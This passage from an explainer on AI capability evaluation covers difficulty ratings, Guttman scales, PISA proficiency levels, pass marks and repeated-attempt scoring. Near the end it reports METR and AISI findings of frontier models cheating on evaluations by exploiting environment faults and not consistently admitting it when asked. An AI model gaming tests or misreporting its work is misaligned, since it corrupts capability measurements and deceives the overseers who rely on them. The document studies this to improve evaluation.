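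Romero and colleagues then compared their estimates with ADeLe's ratings to see whether ten times fewer people could solve a problem with each added level. The fitted value of B varied by scale, from about 32 for volume to 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about one person in 700 could solve a level 4 problem in knowledge, but only one in a million could solve one in volume. For comprehension, B was close to 1, so problems with higher ratings were barely harder for people. On the scale for understanding other minds, higher-rated problems even appeared easier, probably because there were so few of them.

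The exact values depend on the LLM's estimates and deserve little trust, but they don't support treating the same level on two ADeLe scales as equally difficult. A model with an ability of 4 in knowledge and 3 in attention may not be stronger in knowledge by human standards.

### Matching systems to jobs

An employer choosing an AI system usually wants to know how it will perform on tasks that no benchmark contains. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to judging a high jumper. Knowing that someone can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that they cleared 85% of their jumps, because the percentage depends on how high the bar was.

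The August 2026 study measured the abilities of six AI systems with an ADeLe-style set of rated problems. The researchers asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was to their work, then combined these weights with the systems' abilities to estimate how suitable each system was. Rating workplace tasks with the same rubrics would have been ideal, but few datasets of such tasks exist, and asking employees to rate everything they do would take too long.

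The AI systems' performance varied more between abilities than between model families, and different kinds of work relied on much the same core abilities. If these findings hold, an employer may learn more by asking which parts of a job to automate than by comparing suppliers.

An ability's importance to a job is different from the level of that ability the job demands. For example, a job might weight memory and language at 45% each and object recognition at 10%. A system that scored 5, 5 and 0 out of 5 on these would have a weighted average of 4.5, although it would fail at anything that required recognising an object. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't check whether a system meets a required minimum, and they recommend using it to choose what to pilot.

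### Difficulty set by a dial

Some problems have an adjustable setting, such as the number of digits in a sum or the number of pieces in a puzzle. Testers can use it to generate any number of levels without experts, timings or rubrics. But the order of the levels is meaningful only if raising the setting makes the problem require more skill.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used four puzzles of adjustable size to test models trained to reason at length. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary LLMs did about as well as the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles but worse on somewhat larger ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds collapsed. The paper treated this as evidence of a basic limit in the models' reasoning.

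Adding discs to the Tower of Hanoi mostly makes the solution longer. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, and a simple rule gives every one of them. Suppose a system follows the rule correctly 99.9% of the time, however many discs there are:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero |

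The system seems to hit a wall at around ten discs, although its skill at choosing a move never changes.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested this explanation by asking several of the same models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take more than 160,000 tokens, even at five tokens per move. The test was preliminary, and the program for this puzzle is so well known that the models may have remembered it. Still, the test shows that a model may fail to list the moves even if it knows how to find them.

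The comment also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the number of moves grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. But each step allows many possible moves, and finding the shortest solution is a hard computational problem. A model might therefore complete a hundred moves of the Tower of Hanoi and still fail a much shorter puzzle that requires more planning.

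A different fault affected River Crossing, in which pairs of characters must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some starting positions in the original experiments had no solution. Even a perfect solver would fail these, so they make the highest levels look harder than they are. In a reply to critics, *The Illusion of Thinking* stresses that the models collapsed early on this puzzle, and suggests that they had trouble checking the rules while planning.

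The paper's strongest reply is a test in which the models were given the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and only had to carry it out, yet did no better. Critics suggested that the models already knew the method, so the researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle with shorter solutions, and again found no meaningful improvement. This fits the calculation above, because knowing a method doesn't prevent mistakes in applying it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether reliable execution is part of reasoning. It is part of mastery, but a tester should report it separately from the ability to find a method.

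Slips alone don't explain everything, though. The reasoning models used fewer tokens once a puzzle was beyond their limits, whereas a system that kept applying the rule would use more.

ADeLe's developers rated all four puzzles and found that the demand for reasoning stayed at middling levels, while volume varied widely. They concluded that the collapse came mainly from volume. The models in this dispute date from 2025, so the sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to the limits of current models. But the same question arises for any test with a size setting.

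For example, the sums 4111 + 3222 and 4999 + 3001 both add four-digit numbers, but only the second has a carry that runs from the last column to the first, the kind that the small models in Baeumel and colleagues' study couldn't predict. A tester can separate the effect of carries from that of length by lengthening the chain of carries while keeping the number of digits fixed, then adding digits while keeping the chain the same length.

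### How far to trust the ratings

Prunty and colleagues respond to the concern that it is circular to have an LLM rate the problems used to test LLMs. They say that the rater only applies rubrics written by human experts, and that its ratings agree with people's. There is also some evidence that the choice of rater matters little. The predictors worked almost as well when DeepSeek-V3 rated the problems instead of GPT-4o, and only moderately worse when a much smaller Llama model did.

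GPT-4o might also misjudge the very problems it can't solve. For example, a problem that looks like research mathematics may have a one-line solution, and a rater that misses it will rate the problem too high. Across ADeLe's scales, there was almost no average correlation between GPT-4o's disagreements with people and its failures on the same problems. This is only weak evidence against such a bias, because each scale had only about 50 problems and the correlations for individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38.

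The choice of abilities is harder to defend. Prunty and colleagues also use 18, but their list includes several kinds of memory and leaves out specialist knowledge, even though the two teams share members. The results also do not show that any one list is correct. Predictors using only six of ADeLe's 19 ratings ranked pairs correctly 81% of the time on familiar tasks, compared with 84% for the full set, and they did almost equally well on new benchmarks. The most useful ratings also differed between model families. A list of abilities can therefore be useful for prediction without describing how an AI system works.

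The ratings can explain only so much, because a prediction also depends on how abilities combine. ADeLe's developers give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 facing a problem with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure and attribute it to the second ability, which is two levels below the demand. Using the Rasch curve to convert each gap between ability and demand into a chance of success gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If the problem requires four separate successes, the overall chance is the product of these, 7%. But one of the formulas the developers tried takes the geometric mean of the four chances, which is 52%.

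Most real problems also make several heavy demands at once. GPT-4o rated one medical question 5 for applied science, 4 for natural science and 3 for logic. If a model fails the question, the ratings alone don't show which demand was responsible. To find out, a tester could supply the medical facts and ask again. If the model then succeeds, it probably lacked that knowledge. If it still fails, the tester could simplify the logic next.

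## Whether problems that are harder for people are harder for AI

Testers usually rank levels by how hard the problems are for people, whether they use experts' labels, completion times or rubrics. Readers then tend to assume that a system that passes one level can also do the levels below it. This is a fairly safe assumption about a person. Someone who can do long division can almost certainly subtract, because long division involves subtraction at every step. For an AI system, the assumption depends on whether problems that are harder for people are also harder for the system.

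### The staircase assumption

In 1944 Louis Guttman described a kind of test on which the assumption holds perfectly. On a *Guttman scale*, anyone who solves a problem also solves every easier one. Here are four imaginary pupils and four sums, from easiest to hardest, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Pupil | 3 + 4 | 23 + 45 | 47 + 25 | 478 + 356 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
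| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the first three rows, every solved sum is easier than every failed one, so Carla's score is enough to work out which sums she solved. Dev has the same score but breaks this pattern, because he failed 23 + 45 and solved two harder sums. Four problems allow 16 combinations of success and failure, and only five fit the pattern. With ten problems, only 11 of 1,024 combinations fit.

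The *coefficient of reproducibility* measures how close a table comes to a perfect staircase:

1 − errors / total results

An error is a result that differs from what the pupil's score predicts. Dev's score of 3 predicts success on the first three sums and failure on the last, so two of his results are errors. The coefficient for the table is therefore 1 − 2/16 = 0.875, just under the usual benchmark of 0.90. But Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, found in simulations that the coefficient depends on how widely the test-takers' abilities vary, so a high value may only mean that the group's abilities varied widely.

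Real results always contain some errors, and the Rasch model predicts how many to expect. If a solver gets exactly one of two problems right, the chance that it was the harder one is

1 / (1 + e^d)

where d is the gap in difficulty. The solver's ability cancels out. With a gap of 1, the harder problem is the one solved 27% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 5% of the time. An occasional failure on an easy problem is therefore normal. It is more worrying if a system fails problems far below its level, or fails the same easy problem on every attempt.

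*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) checked whether models' right and wrong answers on medical benchmarks followed the expected order of difficulty. It found models at every level of accuracy whose answers did not, so a model's total score doesn't show whether problems that are harder for people are also harder for the model.

### Evidence that the two orders agree

In large samples, AI success tends to fall as problems get harder for people. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks. They rated difficulty with simple measures, such as the number of carries in a sum, and used a survey to convert these into the share of people expected to fail. All the models succeeded noticeably less often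 on harder problems.

A much newer model shows the same trend. van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, wrote 200 Dutch puzzles that each give three clues to one word. For example, *advocaat* is the surname of a football coach, an alcoholic drink and the Dutch for "lawyer". Three people attempted each puzzle, and the models saw the clues in all six possible orders. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, with two weaker models:

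| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 3 27B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 72.5% | 21.3% | 3.5% |
| One | 47 | 90.4% | 33.3% | 6.4% |
| Two | 53 | 93.4% | 41.5% | 1.9% |
| All three | 57 | 95.3% | 55.8% | 8.2% |

Sol and Gemma did better with each row down the table. Mistral solved so few puzzles that its results show no clear trend. But three people are too few to measure a puzzle's difficulty precisely. People solved the puzzles 54% of the time, so if all 200 had been equally hard, chance alone would have left about 19 that none of the three solved.

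People and models agree partly because some of the same features make a puzzle hard for both. Puzzles with common words as answers were easier for both, presumably because those words appear more often in what people read and in what models are trained on.

### How much they disagree

The trend leaves most of the differences between problems unexplained. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collected 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, with error rates based on hundreds of thousands of students. Those error rates accounted for 27% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy when the models answered immediately, and 18% when they could reason first. The points assigned to each question, which reflect the examiners' judgement of its difficulty, accounted for only 15% and 5%, respectively.

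The strongest models answer almost every question correctly, which leaves little variation to explain. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, or about two wrong answers in 339. The study also had to leave out the exam's easiest questions because nobody publishes error rates for them. Failures on those questions would be the clearest sign that difficulty for AI doesn't follow difficulty for people.

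Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, did include easy questions. They took questions from four exams for which the difficulty for human test-takers was already known. They then gave the questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that people and models found the questions hard in exactly the same order:

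| Exam | Rank correlation | Hardest third for people: solved by over 90% of models | Easiest third for people: failed by most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The last two columns show that nearly all the extreme disagreement comes from questions that are hard for people but easy for models. The reverse is rare, so the correlations are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that problems harder for people are harder for AI. The medical correlation is especially low because three-quarters of the questions were each solved by over 90% of the 21 models. At most two models failed each of those questions, which is too few failures to rank them by difficulty.

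A single model can also fail many easy questions without this showing in the last column. If each of the 21 models failed a different tenth of the easy questions, there would be hardly any question that most of them failed, and the column would still show about 0%. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular model needs that model's results on easy questions.

Whether the same problems are hard for people and AI also depends on the subject. Test developers have tried using LLMs in place of the students who normally try out new exam questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that the order of difficulty for LLMs can largely match the order for people, but how closely varies widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, ten LLMs consistently made the questions look easier than they were for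 students.

### Failing easy problems while solving hard ones

The 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues found no range of difficulty in which any model could be trusted not to make mistakes, apart from GPT-4 on the easier science questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% even on the easiest problems of any kind. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on problems of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Some models could add very long numbers but failed when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeeded when the same sum was written as "3913 + 92 =".

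One objection to such findings, which that example suggests, is that the wording may have caused the failure. In that case the addition was easy but understanding the request was hard, and a difficulty measure based on carries doesn't account for that. Another objection is that 3913 + 92 is easier than a 50-digit sum only on average, so a particular solver could still have trouble with it.

*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoided the second objection by pairing problems so that the harder one contains the easier one. For example, the easy question might ask how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows, so solving it properly requires working out the number of bedrooms.

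There were 732 pairs, covering mathematics, programming and following instructions. The *consistency score* is the chance that a model solves the easy problem of a pair given that it has solved the hard one:

CS = Σ P(aᵢ) P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ)

Here P(aᵢ) is the model's chance of solving the easy problem in pair i, P(bᵢ) is its chance of solving the hard one, and the sums run over all pairs. A model that always solved the easy problem when it could solve the hard one would score 100%. GPT-4 Turbo, the most consistent model, scored 96.8% in mathematics, 91.8% in following instructions and 88.1% in programming.

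The programming result is weaker than it sounds because GPT-4 Turbo solved 85.5% of the easy programming problems overall, and its expected success rate was less than three percentage points higher when it had solved the harder version. Like AISI's 73%, the score doesn't show whether the model fails occasionally on every problem or always on the same ones. Repeated attempts at each easy problem would show which.

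These models are now old, and the error rates have certainly fallen. But newer models sometimes fail easy problems by reasoning too much, which the older ones mostly did not do. Park and colleagues tested models on 204 exam questions that fewer than 60% of students got wrong. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-VL-32B failed 11 questions that it had solved without reasoning, in some cases because it replaced a textbook method with a more elaborate one. Two other models failed seven and four such questions. Reasoning still helped overall, raising Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 6.5% to 61.7%.

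### Average order and problem-by-problem order

There is fairly good evidence that an AI system's average success rate falls from each difficulty level to the next. The evidence is much weaker that a system that solves one problem will also solve any problem ranked below it, though people often merge the two claims.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.3% of the Dutch puzzles that all three people solved and 72.5% of those that none of them solved. If one puzzle is picked at random from each group, the chance that Sol solves only the one that was easy for people is 0.953 × 0.275 = 26%, and the chance that it solves only the hard one is 0.725 × 0.047 = 3.4%. The puzzles that were harder for people were therefore harder for Sol on average, but when Sol solves just one of the pair, it is the one that no person solved about one time in nine. Nearly half of Sol's failures were on puzzles that at least one person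 had solved.

The order can even run backwards for part of a test while the averages look perfect. Imagine a mathematics test with 100 problems at each level, 80 in words only and 20 with a diagram:

| Level | Words only | With a diagram | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85% |
| 2 | 70 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 78% |
| 3 | 55 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 67% |
| 4 | 35 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 50% |

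The last column falls steadily, as expected, but success on problems with a diagram rises from 25% at level 1 to 75% at level 4. This could happen if the easy problems require the solver to read a value off the diagram, while the text of the hard ones gives all the necessary numbers. The easy problems would then demand more of an ability that the system lacks. A reader who saw only the averages would wrongly expect the system to do best on the easiest diagram problems.

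Even closely related models can differ in which problems are hard for them. Among the 23 Korean exam questions that at least 93% of students got wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B solved six with reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model a quarter of the size with a lower overall score, solved nine, including only four of those six. With so few questions, the smaller model's lead could be luck, but the small overlap shows that the questions hardest for students did not form a single level that a model either reached or didn't.

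### Training on one band of difficulty

A person who practises hard problems usually keeps or improves the skills that easy ones need. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested whether the same is true of LLMs. They took six datasets in subjects such as school science and mathematics and ranked the problems in each by difficulty with the Rasch model, using results from between 4,354 and 5,870 LLMs. They then divided each dataset into ten equal bands, trained seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on one band at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

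The gains were smaller in bands further from the one used for training. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest band did well on nearby bands but much worse from the middle of the range upwards. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest band made the model worse at easy problems than it had been with no extra training. However, training on any band of ARC, a set of school science questions, made almost no difference, and on GSM8K the gains spread more widely for Qwen models but not for Llama models.

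Earlier studies found that training a model on easy problems can improve its performance on hard problems almost as much as training it on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues think those studies overestimated the effect because they sorted problems by human measures of difficulty, into only two or three bands. If the "hard" band contains many problems that are easy for models, success on it doesn't show that a model has learned to solve hard ones.

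Their own experiment also has limits. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and each trained for five passes over a narrow set of problems. A tenth of ARC is only 117 questions, so some of the losses may come from overfitting. Developers of leading models also train on far larger mixtures. The experiment shows that improvement at one level need not bring improvement at the others, but it doesn't show how uneven the leading models are.

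Kordi and colleagues also compared their ranking with human measures of difficulty, including school grade, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the answer. Most of the correlations were weak. The number of steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. These measures are only rough substitutes for human difficulty, since a problem with a long answer isn't necessarily hard, so the comparison is weaker evidence about people than the exam studies are. The model-based ranking worked better for models. Accuracy fell consistently as the bands got harder, even for Qwen3 models, which weren't used to create the ranking.

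### What a pass at level 4 implies about levels 1 to 3

A system that passes level 4 of a test ordered by human difficulty probably has a higher average success rate at levels 1 to 3. But it may still be unable to solve some kinds of problems at those levels, or be too unreliable there for unsupervised use. A system that fails a level may also be able to solve some problems above it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the puzzles that all three people had failed to solve.

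Testing the lower levels matters partly because most ordinary work is easy. Suppose a user has 900 easy puzzles, like those all three people solved in the Dutch study, and 100 hard ones, like those none of them solved. If Sol fails each kind at the same rate as in the study, it will fail about 42 easy puzzles and 28 hard ones, so most of its failures will be on easy puzzles even though it fails fewer than 5% of them.

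People can't be relied on to catch these failures. In the 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues asked participants to judge whether models' answers were right. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple, were the only problems on which both the models and the participants rarely made errors.

Evaluators also need to retest lower levels when a new version of a model comes out, because training aimed at hard problems may not help with easy ones. Kordi and colleagues make this point about benchmarks that contain only very difficult problems, such as the AIME. Failures on easy problems can also distort results at higher levels, as they did with the fitted curve used to estimate METR's time horizons.

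A tester should therefore report the success rate at every level, along with any kinds of easy problem that the system fails repeatedly.

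## How many problems must be solved to pass a level

Evaluators need more than success rates to decide which levels a system has passed. They need a pass mark and enough problems at each level to tell whether the system meets it. Exam boards have long experience with both, because a licensing exam has to turn every score into a pass or a fail.

### Pass marks from expert judgement

Boards usually ask experts to imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass. In the *Angoff method*, a panel of perhaps 5 to 15 experts goes through the test, and each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would solve each problem. The board averages the estimates for each problem and adds up the averages. A test of five sums might produce these figures:

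| Sum | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | 98% |
| 23 + 45 | 90% |
| 47 + 25 | 75% |
| 478 + 356 | 60% |
| 4999 + 3001 | 47% |

The estimates add up to 3.7, so the board would set the pass mark at 4 out of 5. In a common variant, the experts first take the test, then see each other's estimates and real candidates' results, and revise their estimates over several rounds.

The *bookmark method* requires only one judgement from each expert. The board lists the problems in order of measured difficulty, and the expert places a bookmark where the candidate's chance of success drops below a set figure, often two-thirds. In the Rasch model, a solver with a two-thirds chance has an ability 0.69 above the problem's difficulty. If the problem at the bookmark has a difficulty of 1, the pass mark is an ability of 1.69. If the board had required an 80% chance, the same bookmark would give a pass mark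 of 2.39.

Both methods are hard to apply to AI. Teachers have met many pupils who barely pass and know what those pupils tend to get wrong, but nobody has similar experience with barely competent AI systems. The bookmark method also needs problems ranked in a single order of difficulty, which AI systems follow only loosely. Experts could imagine a barely competent human professional instead, though a system might reach that person's score by solving quite different problems.

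Boards sometimes set the pass mark by testing real people instead of imagining candidates. They test one group known to be competent and one known not to be, and put the mark where the two groups' score distributions cross. To do this for AI, testers would need some systems they already knew had mastered the skill.

### How PISA divides a scale into levels

PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, uses item response theory to place students and problems on one scale, then divides the scale into levels. The OECD's *Proficiency Scale Construction* (2014) calls this division "essentially arbitrary", because nothing on the scale marks where one level ends and the next begins. But the OECD did decide that a student at a level should solve at least half of a set of problems spread evenly across that level.

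The rule is hardest to meet for a student at the very bottom of a level. Let x be the width of the level on the Rasch scale, and let RP (the "response probability") be the chance that a student solves a problem located at the student's own position. The student at the bottom will solve half the problems on average if they have an even chance on the one in the middle, which is x/2 above them. The rule therefore requires

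RP ≥ exp(x/2) / (1 + exp(x/2)).

For a level 0.8 units wide, RP must be at least 60%. The OECD uses 62%, which also works for slightly wider levels, up to about 0.97 units. With a width of 0.8, students have these chances:

| Student's position | Easiest problems in the level | Hardest problems in the level | Average across the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the level | 62% | 42% | 52% |
| Top of the level | 78% | 62% | 70% |

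The OECD describes students at the top of a level as having mastered it, even though they still fail about three in ten of its problems. "Mastery" usually suggests much more reliable success than that.

A stricter RP would lower students' levels even if their answers stayed the same. If the OECD had chosen 80%, each student would be about 0.9 units lower relative to the problems, which is more than one level. According to the OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices*, which covers the 2022 survey, the statistical model defines a problem's difficulty by a 50% chance of success, but PISA often uses 62% when it describes levels that represent mastery.

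In the 2012 mathematics test, each level below level 6 was 62.3 points wide, so level 4 ran from 544.7 to 607.0. Level 6 started at 669.3 and had no upper limit, so the rule about solving half the problems doesn't apply to it. One published level 6 problem, about the geometry of a revolving door, had a difficulty of 840. If 62.3 points equal 0.8 units, a student at the bottom of level 6 would solve it about 15% of the time. The top level of an AI test is often open-ended too, like AISI's "expert" level.

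Fixed boundaries are useful because a level keeps its meaning when the people taking the test change. The OECD set the average mathematics score at 500 in 2003, which is in level 3. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the average has since fallen to 463, which would be in level 2 by the 2012 boundaries. If the OECD defined levels by rank, the average student would stay at the same level even if all students got worse at mathematics.

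### What a perfect score supports

PISA reports on whole populations, not individual students. AI testers want to assess one system, and they may have only a few problems at the level that interests them.

For example, AISI's July 2026 suite had eight expert tasks. If a system's true success rate on such tasks is p, its chance of solving all eight is p^8. That chance is 5% when

p = 0.05^(1/8) = 69%.

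With any lower success rate, a perfect score would be even less likely. Eight successes out of eight therefore support, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of only about 69% or more. Higher rates take many more problems:

| Problems, all solved | Success rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 69% or more |
| 14 | 81% or more |
| 59 | 95% or more |
| 299 | 99% or more |

A single failure makes a big difference. Seven successes out of eight support only the claim that the success rate is at least 53%. To show a rate of at least 95%, a tester needs 59 problems if no failures are allowed and 93 if one is.

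These calculations assume that the problems are a random sample of those the level is meant to cover. If testers pick the problems that are easiest to score automatically, even 299 successes show little about the kinds of problems the testers left out.

Few AI tests have 59 problems at each level. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that the leading models' time horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, but METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. The fitted curve also uses results from shorter and longer tasks, so METR's estimates are less fragile than this suggests. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, as part of a larger expansion. The expansion reduced the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

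### Three scores from repeated attempts

AI systems often give different answers to the same problem, so testers usually let them try each problem several times. They can then report three different scores:

- The average success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed.
- The share of problems solved at least once in k attempts is often written pass@k.
- The share of problems solved in all k attempts is often written pass^k.

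If a system has a 70% chance on every attempt and the attempts are independent, four attempts give

at least one success: 1 − 0.3^4 = 99%

four successes: 0.7^4 = 24%.

Someone could truthfully describe this system as solving 99%, 70% or 24% of the problems. The 24% it solves on every attempt bears most directly on mastery, because mastery requires reliability. The 99% it solves at least once shows what the system can do at all, which matters when a user can make many attempts and recognise a success, as an attacker looking for one way into a network can. Both figures depend heavily on k, the number of attempts at each problem, so neither means much unless the tester reports it. A system that succeeds on 95% of attempts solves 81% of problems every time in four attempts, but only 36% every time in twenty.

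Real attempts are rarely independent in this sense, because some problems are much easier for a system than others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50% time horizon at the time. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would get the same result all six times on only about 3% of them, so luck can't explain the pattern of consistent results. However, six successes in six runs support a true success rate of only 61% or more on that task, which is not enough to say that GPT-5 always solves it.

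The next table compares this pattern with two others that have the same average. It assumes that "sometimes" means half the time.

| Pattern of success | Average | At least once in four | Four out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task solved half the time | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| A third always, a third never, a third half the time | 50% | 65% | 35% |
| Half always, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% |

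Trying again works well when the system in the first row fails, but it doesn't help with the system in the last row. For that system, the user needs to find out which tasks it can do, and can then rely on it for those. The table also shows why testers should calculate the second and third scores separately for each problem and then average them. Raising GPT-5's 50% average to the fourth power would give 6% instead of 35%.

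### Why more attempts don't replace more problems

Repeated attempts at the same problems show whether a system solves them reliably, but they don't widen the range of problems tested. Suppose a system makes six attempts at each of ten problems and succeeds all 60 times. The table of perfect scores gives a minimum success rate of 95% for 60 successes, but that figure doesn't apply here because the attempts cover only ten problems. If the system can't do a tenth of the problems that the skill covers, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of those problems is among the ten. With 60 different problems, that chance would be about 0.2%.

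The pattern in GPT-5's results makes it possible to estimate how much the extra attempts are worth. The variance of a single result with a 50% success rate is 0.25. Under the assumption used in the table, two-thirds of that variance (0.167) comes from differences between tasks and one-third (0.083) from differences between attempts at the same task. With n tasks and k attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

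(0.167 + 0.083/k) / n.

With six attempts at each of ten tasks, the variance of the average score is 0.018, about the same as with one attempt at each of 14 different tasks. The 50 extra attempts therefore reduce the variance about as much as adding four tasks would. Even unlimited attempts at the original ten tasks would reduce it only as much as adding five.

### Successes and failures that should not count

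Testers can correct a multiple-choice score for lucky guesses. If a system scores S on questions with m options and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of answers it knows is about

K = (S − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

If a system guesses at random on the questions it can't answer, a score of 70% on questions with four options suggests that it can answer (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60% of them without guessing. A tester who wants that share to be 80% should set the pass mark at 85%.

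The correction assumes that a system either can solve a question or guesses at random among all the options. If it can always rule out two of the four options on questions it can't solve, its guesses are right half the time, and a score of 70% means that it can solve only 40%. Guessing can raise scores even more when a system gets several attempts at each question. A system that guesses every answer at random will get about 68% of four-option questions right at least once in four attempts.

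Some systems also find ways round the scoring program. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task doesn't allow. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of agent software. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

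| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

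Whether cheating counted as failure or success used to matter much less. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes if cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted as success.

More than one tester has found models cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat on some of its cyber tasks. Asking the models afterwards was unreliable because they didn't consistently admit to cheating. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing scores, and to the best of its knowledge none of its published results include successful cheating.

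Even a few invalid successes can undermine a claim of high reliability. If a reviewer finds that 3 of 59 successes were invalid and counts them as failures, the success rate that the results support with 95% confidence drops from 95% to 87%.

Failures can be invalid too. METR reviewed many failed attempts by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that some tasks were ambiguous or needed tools that the model didn't have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the released model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that this method is biased because it looked for faults only in tasks that the model had failed. GPT-5's time horizon also rose by about 28%, so the faulty tasks had made both models look weaker without affecting the comparison between them.

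### The cost of a wrong decision

A *false pass* is a pass for a system that hasn't mastered the level, and a *false fail* is a fail for one that has. With a fixed number of problems, moving the pass mark makes one error rarer and the other more common. The table shows this for a test of 20 problems, where a system that has mastered the level solves 95% of such problems and one that hasn't solves 80%:

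| Pass mark | Chance of a false pass | Chance of a false fail |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 41% | 2% |
| 18 of 20 | 21% | 8% |
| 19 of 20 | 7% | 26% |
| 20 of 20 | 1% | 64% |

The best mark depends on what each error costs. If both kinds of system are equally common and both errors cost the same, a mark of 18 has the lowest expected cost. If a false pass costs ten times as much as a false fail, the best mark is 20. If a false fail costs ten times as much, it is 17. The general rule is to pass a system only if the probability that it has mastered the level is greater than

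cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false fail).

When a false pass costs nine times as much as a false fail, for example, the tester should be at least 90% sure.

Requiring a perfect score on 59 problems protects well against false passes, but a system with a true success rate of 99% would still fail 45% of the time. A longer test that allows some failures is usually better. With 100 problems and a pass mark of 90, each error in the example above has a chance of about 1% or less.

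A tester can also use fewer problems by stopping as soon as the result is clear. In a *sequential probability ratio test*, the tester tracks how many times more likely the results are at a 95% success rate than at an 80% one. Each success multiplies this ratio by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and each failure divides it by 4. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of a wrong pass and a 5% chance of a wrong fail, the test ends with a pass when the ratio reaches 19 and with a fail when it drops to 1/19. A system passes if it solves the first 18 problems and fails if it misses the first three. Otherwise, each failure adds about eight to the number of successes needed to pass.

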